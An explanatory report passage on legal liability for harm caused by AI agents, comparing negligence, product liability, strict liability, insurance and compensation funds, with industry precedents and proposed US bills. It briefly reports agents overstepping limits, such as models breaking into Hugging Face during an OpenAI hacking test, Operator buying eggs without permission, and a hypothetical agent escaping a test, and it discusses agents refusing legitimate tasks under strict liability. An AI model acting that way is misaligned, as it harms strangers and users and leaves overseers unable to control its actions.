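Brooks uses an example to show why such an operator takes too little care. A job is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which costs strangers 1,000. Careless work costs 2 and has a 2% chance of causing an accident. Careful work costs 10 and lowers that chance to 1%. A large firm that pays for all the harm can expect a profit of 76 if it is careless (98 − 2 − 20) and 79 if it is careful (99 − 10 − 10), so it takes care.

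A contractor with assets of only 500 can't pay more than 500, so it expects to pay damages of 10 if careless and 5 if careful. Its profit is 86 from careless work and 84 from careful work. Giving the job to the contractor earns the two firms a combined 7, but leaves strangers with 10 of expected harm that nobody pays for. In some other economic models, a firm close to bankruptcy spends heavily on care, because the money would otherwise go to its victims.

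Brooks then assumes that courts sometimes make the large firm pay whatever the contractor can't. The table, calculated from his figures, shows how much the two firms gain from contracting out if the large firm can't check how careful the contractor is.

| Chance that the large firm must pay the rest | Gain if an accident costs 1,000 | Gain if an accident costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 17 |
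| 30% | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 1 | –1 |
| 100% | –3 | –13 |

Brooks concludes that higher damages make large firms contract out less if there is any chance that they will have to pay for harm their contractors cause. His figures support this only if that chance is above one half. If the chance is 30%, doubling the damages doubles the gain from using a contractor. Higher damages for harm by AI agents could therefore lead developers to operate the agents through poorly funded subsidiaries, unless victims can usually collect from the parent company.

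### What companies did when liability grew

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) looked for this kind of avoidance in industries that exposed workers to serious long-term dangers. The resulting diseases can take decades to appear, which gives a company time to move the work elsewhere. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s made this more attractive. Ringleb and Wiggins used regression analysis to study the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the changes in liability to more small firms in risky sectors. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%.

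Barney, Edwards and Ringleb's *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* likewise found that companies facing claims over hazardous materials were less likely to keep all stages of production in-house. The two studies share an author and a similar approach, so they are not fully independent. Counting small firms also doesn't show that any particular large firm handed over dangerous work. New federal workplace safety rules in the same period may also have given companies a reason to use small contractors.

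Brooks cites research by James Rebitzer, who found that petrochemical companies commonly left the safety training and supervision of contract workers to outside firms, although the companies were often better placed to do it themselves. The companies did this partly because of how the law assigned an employer's liability.

In his own study of oil shipping, Brooks found the opposite pattern. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded in 1990 by raising the liability of ships' owners and operators and expressly letting states go further. Of the 23 coastal states, 20 set no limit on liability. Industry groups predicted that large oil companies would leave the shipping to small firms with old ships and few assets.

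Brooks used records from the US Army Corps of Engineers to see who operated the ships carrying crude oil between American ports. The share carried by about 20 large oil companies rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and was 66.7% in 1996. The shift didn't seem to come from changes in pipeline or rail transport. The large companies' tanker shipments rose by 114% in the United States in 1990, compared with 12% in Britain, where liability hadn't changed much and shipments fell back the next year.

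The speed of the change is puzzling. Congress passed the law only in August 1990, and the large companies' share of the American tanker fleet barely moved until 1993. They may have leased more ships, or the way operators were recorded may have changed. Because Brooks counted subsidiaries as part of the large companies, his findings suggest that the companies didn't hand the work to outsiders, but the findings aren't evidence that the parent companies put their own money at risk. Many of the companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names, such as Exxon's SeaRiver. Exxon cited the new law as one reason for the name but denied that it was trying to avoid liability.

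A later dissertation, Wood's *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, supports Brooks's explanation with different data. Some states hold the owner of the oil liable for a spill, as well as the owner of the ship. Tankers owned by large oil companies were more likely than others to call at ports in those states. This is consistent with companies doing risky work themselves when they would have to pay for a contractor's mistakes.

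Together, the studies suggest that companies hand dangerous work to others when the harm is slow and hard to trace, and keep it when the harm is sudden and obviously theirs. AI agents can cause both kinds of harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is sudden and traceable, like an oil spill. But if an agent quietly copies private data that criminals use years later, the company that ran the agent may no longer exist.

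### Making sure the operator can pay

One remedy is a minimum capital requirement. In Brooks's example, the contractor would choose careful work once it had slightly more than 700 to lose. A requirement smaller than the possible harm can therefore still improve care, though accident victims in the example would be left with about 300 in uncompensated losses.

Compulsory insurance could cover the whole loss without tying up as much capital. Like any liability insurance, it encourages companies to take care only if the insurer can check whether they do. Brooks points out that insurers usually limit what they will cover, and that companies may buy too little insurance because they could end up in disputes with the insurer.

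Companies may also look for ways around the requirement. The 1990 oil law made shipping companies prove they could pay much larger claims, but it phased in the new amounts. A shipowner that changed its operator could apply under the old rules and keep the lower amount for another three years. The Coast Guard normally received about 124 applications a month, but in December 1994 it received 615, some covering whole fleets.

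Making the parent company liable removes the advantage of running an agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts already do this in some cases. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon was held criminally liable for its shipping subsidiary's conduct because it controlled the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent can itself be an operator if it manages the part of a subsidiary's business that causes the pollution. By the same reasoning, a developer whose engineers monitor and update an agent would be its operator, even if a subsidiary rented the servers. But a test based on actual control again rewards a parent for not intervening. A law that made parents liable whether or not they intervened would avoid this problem.

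### The nuclear rule

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for nuclear damage and must have insurance or other funds to pay for it. Victims can't claim from anyone else, including the company that designed the reactor. The operator can recover money from a supplier only in narrow circumstances, such as when their contract allows it.

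The United States reaches a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a victim may sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays. If the damage exceeds that insurance, the operators of all large reactors contribute to a common fund.

The rule is simple for victims, and it lets insurers put all the money they are willing to risk into one policy. It also protects a company that supplies a $10,000 valve from a claim for billions. India's 2010 law instead let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign suppliers largely stayed away, and in December 2025 India's parliament replaced the law with one that dropped this provision.

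The drawback is that a supplier may know more about the danger than the operator. General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi supplied the reactors at Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami caused a nuclear disaster in 2011. Thousands of people sued the suppliers, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because Japanese law makes only the plant's operator liable. Nuclear operators at least employ nuclear engineers, and regulators examine a reactor's design before the reactor runs.

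A hotel chain that runs an AI agent under license lacks a nuclear operator's expertise, and nobody approves the agent's design. If a nuclear-style rule made the chain solely liable, the developer would escape liability, even though it is the one company that knows how the model was trained and can retrain it. Developers would then have a strong reason to license their agents instead of hosting them. This problem doesn't arise when a developer runs its own agent, because the supplier and the operator are the same company. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids the problem for catastrophic harm by making developers liable and exempting the businesses that deploy their models.

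### Insurance for AI agents

Compulsory insurance would work only if insurers were willing to sell it, and some have been moving to exclude harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. If a hotel's policy contains such an exclusion, the hotel's promise to indemnify a developer is worth less, and so is a guest's claim against the hotel.

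Specialist companies have begun to sell insurance for AI systems. Armilla sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits agents against its own safety standard and offers to insure those that pass. These audits could improve oversight, because the insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous agent.

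Agents are difficult to insure because many of them can fail at once, and insurers rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. Weil and colleagues point out that many applications may depend on the same few models, so one faulty model could harm the customers of thousands of businesses. They expect the worst disasters could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which may be more than insurers can cover.

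Anthropic has given investors a similar warning. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company filed publicly on October 26, 2026 to sell its shares, and that 93 of the filing's 335 pages covered risks. One risk is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic said one insurer or even the whole industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

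Anthropic says it could face claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn over what its agents do. It says the law hasn't settled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else, or when those actions legally bind the person who deployed the agent. An agent with access to a customer's systems could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, and the liability caps in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" (Free Press Journal).

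The filing suggests that Anthropic can't count on contracts and insurance to remove its liability. It doesn't show that Anthropic expects large claims. Companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors can sue over one they left out. Ordinary claims, such as those over cancelled bookings, would be small beside Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, though it also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. Anthropic would be judgment-proof mainly in a catastrophe, when victims would most need it to pay.

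### Companies that offer to pay

Some companies openly accept liability instead. Waymo accepts it for its driving system in every city where it operates. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, although it had no cars with that mode on sale at the time.

Changing Lanes argues that these promises help outsiders judge safety, because a company that trusts its system will accept liability more readily than one that doesn't. Suppose one developer's agents cause ten failures a year and another's cause 100, and each failure costs a stranger $50,000. A promise to pay for all of them would cost the first developer $500,000 a year and the second $5 million. If customers together would pay an extra $2 million a year to a developer that made the promise, only the safer developer would gain by making it.

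For the signal to work, the company must promise more than the law requires. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert, argued in 2023 that Mercedes-Benz had accepted only liability for product defects, which it could not have escaped. The company must also be able to pay, since making such a promise costs a judgment-proof firm nothing.

The second condition can exclude safe small companies. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor warned in a 2012 article that strict liability could make automated cars uninsurable for smaller firms. Changing Lanes argues in response that people made the same prediction in 1993 about technologies such as adaptive cruise control, which carmakers then sold for decades without special legal protection. It also expects insurers to find a promise made in advance easier to price than the risk of a jury verdict like the one against Tesla. But it acknowledges that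 a $200 million punitive award could destroy a small firm whether or not the firm expected it.

Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made such promises about copyright, offering to defend many of their business customers if someone claims that a model's output infringes one. No major developer is known to have made a similar public promise to strangers harmed by its agents. A developer could start with a limited promise, such as paying up to $50,000 to anyone who loses money because a hosted agent took a harmful step that its user hadn't requested. That would cost little if such failures are as rare as developers hope, and customers could ask its competitors why they wouldn't match it.

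## Which liability rule should apply?

Developers can choose whether to promise to pay strangers their agents harm, and those with the most dangerous agents have the least reason to do so. A legal rule would bind all developers. The rules proposed by lawmakers and researchers differ mainly in what a victim must prove and whether a developer must still pay after taking reasonable care. None of the American bills proposing such rules had become law by early December 2026.

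### Negligence under existing law

If legislators do nothing, courts will probably rely on negligence. Developers, operators and users would each be liable for harm they carelessly cause, mostly injury and property damage. A developer could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that the victim was partly to blame. A developer that also operates the agent would have to meet the same standard of care in both designing and monitoring it.

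Ryan Calo, who expects this outcome, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, that judge-made law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. The Institute for Law & AI warned in testimony to senators that courts may respond slowly because they can only decide the case in front of them.

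Shared-fault rules may also defeat some claims. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission. The reporter had logged Operator into his grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. In four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing, so logging Operator in might defeat his claim there. Another 33 states bar claimants who bear about half the fault or more. These rules matter less to third parties, such as a hotel guest whose booking disappears, because such people have usually done nothing wrong.

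Haykel suggests that courts presume the developer is liable if a victim shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut this by proving that it met the relevant standards or, if there were none, that it had reasonable safeguards. This would help victims who don't have access to the company's internal information, but they would still have to identify a departure from good practice in a field with few agreed standards.

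### Treating an agent as a product

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want product liability to apply to AI. Durbin introduced their AI LEAD Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and he asks why AI should be different (Senator Josh Hawley's office).

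The proposed AI LEAD Act would let victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Developers would be liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Even then, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

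The bill offers several ways to prove a defective design. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a victim could show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill doesn't define. A court could also infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and the incident did not result solely from other causes. This inference would help a victim like PocketOS because nobody would have to find the fault in the model's training.

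The bill fits a developer-operator less well. If OpenAI's staff carelessly let a test continue after an alert, the mistake was in how they ran the agents, which is not obviously a product defect. A victim might have to rely on negligence for that part of the claim. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, addresses this problem slightly better. According to a one-page summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), courts would consider a model's mechanisms for human control when deciding whether it was defective. The model bill would also let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, whereas the AI LEAD Act mostly protects deployers.

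### Failing to stop an agent from hacking

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would amend the main federal hacking statute, which now requires intent. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes separate tests for the two roles:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
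- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Both would face civil claims and criminal charges, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. A developer could defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable.

Both tests would apply to a developer-operator, but a victim could meet the developer test much more easily. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when the models broke into Hugging Face, so it could hardly deny knowing that they had some, and the dispute would be about its safeguards. The victim would probably not meet the operator test, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the attack. A company that carelessly ran another developer's agent might therefore escape liability under this bill, even if it had ignored obvious warnings.

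The bill covers only hacking. If an agent with a valid login cancelled the wrong hotel booking, the guest would need a different legal claim.

### Paying despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, but had not yet formally introduced it as a bill. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer would be responsible for harm its agents caused even if it had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc).

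This rule makes the developer bear the harm that remains after reasonable care, which strangers bear under negligence. The argument for it is that the developer chose to run the agent and earns money from it, while the strangers had no say and gain nothing.

The draft applies to developers whether or not they also run the agent. A developer-operator would clearly be responsible for an agent on its own servers. Responsibility is less clear when a hotel chain builds an agent on a developer's model and chooses its tools and instructions. Congress would have to decide whether that agent still counts as the developer's, since a narrow definition would encourage developers to leave the final assembly to their customers.

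### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, would apply strict liability only to the worst outcomes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill treats frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or storing explosives. Its supporters add that victims can't prove a defect when the developer holds all the evidence about training and safety decisions.

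Only developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be liable. Deployers, users, universities and ordinary software firms would be exempt. As under California's section 1714.46, a developer could not argue that the model acted on its own. Victims could bring class actions and would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. They could still sue under existing negligence and product liability law.

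The harm can come from a single event or build up over 12 months, according to the Future of Life Institute. If a model's agents caused $50,000 in equipment damage 20,000 times in a year, the total would reach $1 billion. But the break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly fall short of the threshold. The bill does not distinguish between a developer that runs its model and one that only supplies it.

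### A compensation fund

Haykel also considers paying victims without asking who was at fault. An industry-financed fund would check only that the harm had happened and was of a type it covered, such as money lost in an unauthorised transaction. The United States has precedents for such a fund. One has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s to people injured by vaccines, and another pays for oil spills when the responsible company can't or won't.

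Nobody yet has enough data to set the contributions. Haykel also warns that safe developers may leave a voluntary fund. Suppose three developers cause $1 million, $2 million and $9 million of harm a year and share the cost equally, at $4 million each. The safest developer would save $3 million by leaving, and the other two would then pay $5.5 million each. A compulsory fund would prevent developers from leaving, but each would still pay only a third of any harm it caused, so it would have less incentive to take care.

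The oil spill fund reduces this problem by compensating victims first and then recovering the money from the responsible company. An AI fund could do the same, and a developer-operator would be easy to pursue because it held both roles. Haykel suggests starting with a small trial, such as a fund for unauthorised payments by financial agents.

### How the proposals compare

The table rates each proposal on its likely effect on oversight and record-keeping, the risk of making agents too cautious, how easily a company could avoid it, and how well it would compensate victims. The ratings are predictions based on the rules' design, since nobody has tried most of them on AI agents.

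| Proposal | Better oversight | Better records | Risk of excess caution | Ease of avoidance | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Some | Little | Low | Fairly easy | Poor |
| AI LEAD Act | Some, mostly in design | Some | Moderate | Harder | Fair, if there is a defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Strong for hacking | Mixed | Moderate in security work | Fairly hard for developers | Good for hacking only |
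| CLAIM Act | Strong | Little | High | Hard, unless the developer can't pay | Good |
| ARCH Act | Strong for catastrophes | Little | Low for everyday tasks | Hard, unless the developer can't pay | For catastrophes only |
| Compensation fund | Weak, unless it recovers its costs | Potentially good | Low | Easy if voluntary | Good for the losses it covers |

**Oversight.** Negligence rewards monitoring that a court can observe, and the AI LEAD Act rewards safer design but not necessarily attentive staff. The AI Agent Accountability Act requires reasonable safeguards, but only against hacking. Under the CLAIM Act, a developer saves money whenever it prevents a failure, by whatever means. The ARCH Act creates the same incentive to prevent catastrophes, but little incentive to prevent ordinary failures. A fund spreads the cost across the industry, which weakens the incentive unless the fund recovers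 payments from the company at fault.

**Records.** Under negligence, missing logs often protect the company. The CLAIM Act would do little to change this, because a victim would still have to show whose agent caused the harm. The same is true of the ARCH Act, although a catastrophe would bring in government investigators. The AI LEAD Act does somewhat better by letting courts infer a defect from the incident. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would need records to prove that its safeguards were reasonable, but the same records could show that it knew about the danger. Companies would have less to hide under a no-fault fund, which could refuse to cover those that kept poor logs.

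**Caution.** A developer can defend against a negligence claim by showing that it was reasonable for the agent to act, so it has little reason to make the agent refuse legitimate tasks. It may be warier under the AI LEAD Act because nobody knows what courts will call "manifestly unreasonable". The AI Agent Accountability Act could lead models to refuse legitimate security work, such as testing a hospital's defences with its permission. The risk of such refusals is greatest under the CLAIM Act, since the developer would pay for every failure but earn only its fee from a success. The ARCH Act might delay the release of a powerful model, but it shouldn't make agents refuse routine tasks such as booking hotels. A fund that shares the cost of each failure gives developers the least reason to make agents overcautious.

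A developer can try to avoid negligence liability by calling its agent supervised or having someone else run it. This is harder under the AI LEAD Act, which puts most of the liability on developers and has a separate part on "unconscionable liability limitations" (Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*). The AI Agent Accountability Act gives developers their own duty, so hiring an operator would not remove it. The CLAIM and ARCH Acts also keep liability with the developer, but under either one, a claimant can't collect more than a bankrupt company has. A company could avoid a voluntary fund by not joining.

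**Compensation.** Negligence leaves many victims unpaid, particularly those with purely financial losses. Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim would still have to show a defect, inadequate warning or broken warranty. Hacked businesses could recover their investigation costs under the AI Agent Accountability Act, because the statute it amends already covers those costs. The CLAIM Act would remove the need to prove carelessness, which is the main obstacle for most strangers. The ARCH Act offers nothing for ordinary harm. A fund could pay quickly, but only for the kinds of loss it lists.

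For a developer-operator, the CLAIM Act's approach seems the best of these, because the company controls nearly everything that could prevent the harm. It would work better with a legal duty to keep logs and reduced damages for careless victims. The case for it is weaker when the user gave a hosted agent reckless instructions or far too much access, and the user should then bear part of the loss.

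### Would it slow useful products?

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China.

Strict liability would make developers drop some uses of AI. Society gains when a dropped task is worth less than its expected harm. But developers may also drop valuable tasks because their fees are too low to cover the damages, which is the main reason to hesitate over the CLAIM Act.

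The comparison with China is less persuasive. A liability rule can apply to any company that does business in the United States, and the AI LEAD Act would require foreign AI providers to register a legal agent there, presumably so that victims can sue them. American developers would still pay more for harm in the United States than Chinese companies pay for harm in China, but that would not put them at a disadvantage in competing for American customers.

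Strict liability might also favour large firms. A $5 million claim could bankrupt a start-up, while OpenAI or Google could easily pay it. But many small AI companies build on other companies' models, and a rule like the ARCH Act's, which would make only the model's developer liable, would protect them. Strict liability may even give a judgment-proof start-up an unfair advantage.

### Harm too large to pay for

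No company can pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of damages won't make companies take enough care. Suppose an agent creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer has $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million on a precaution that would remove the risk.

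Gabriel Weil and colleagues propose expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic risks that nobody can insure, so that developers pay for the risk before a disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. They expect insurers to have to consider "near miss" scenarios. Weil developed the idea in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

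In the example, the developer's calculation leaves out $95 million of expected harm a year. Suppose that about once every five years the same weakness causes a near miss, in which an agent escapes a test and does $1 million of damage. An extra $475 million for each near miss would cost the developer an average of $95 million a year. It could afford this and would then have a reason to buy the $50 million precaution.

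The hardest part is estimating the chance of disaster. If it were really 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $47.5 million, and a court would have little evidence to tell the two figures apart. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. An award of 475 times the compensation would need a major change in the law.

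Near misses are also easy to hide, and a $475 million penalty gives companies a strong reason to hide them. A court could reduce the award for a company that reported the incident promptly and increase it for one that didn't. Even so, some disasters may happen without an earlier near miss, and then the award would never influence the developer.

### Lawsuits or regulation

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, shares Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that liability would do more for safety than new rules.

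A good argument for this position is that companies know far more about their models than regulators do. A company that expects to pay for harm can choose its own precautions, while a regulator has to know which precautions work and may require ones that are useless a year later.

But the argument works only if companies expect to pay. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who says it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies are legally responsible for keeping their models from contributing to harm. In a framework published in 2026, the White House opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools and asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability, The Fulcrum reports. Protection from liability for misuse wouldn't help a developer that runs its own agents, since no third party is misusing them. But a broad dislike of open-ended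 liability is hard to reconcile with Bessent's claim, particularly if it leads the administration to oppose bills like Trahan's that would close the gaps in existing law.

Some politicians would rather have mandatory rules. On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, told the hearing the next day that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, recommended requiring evaluations while developers build and use their models internally, and preserving agents' written reasoning. Lawsuits can't easily achieve either, because courts normally get involved only after the harm, when the records may no longer exist.

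Another option is to protect developers from some claims if they meet certain conditions. Haykel describes a California bill, SB 813, that would give developers a defence against injury and property damage claims if they passed audits by state-licensed private organisations. A federal bill, the RISE Act, would protect developers from claims over errors their systems made when used by professionals such as doctors, provided the developers published detailed documentation. Haykel worries that auditors would compete for business by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. He suggests limiting immunity to claims by customers, who agreed to use the agent, so that strangers could still sue.

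Robotaxi companies already face both regulation and lawsuits. An injured cyclist can sue Waymo for her medical bills, which a regulator wouldn't pay. But lawsuits did little about the cars that blocked ambulances in San Francisco, and losing its permits cost Cruise far more than it paid in damages. AI agents will probably need both regulation and liability too. Regulation is the better way to secure logs, incident reports and tests for catastrophic risk, while liability gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary failures that regulators didn't anticipate.
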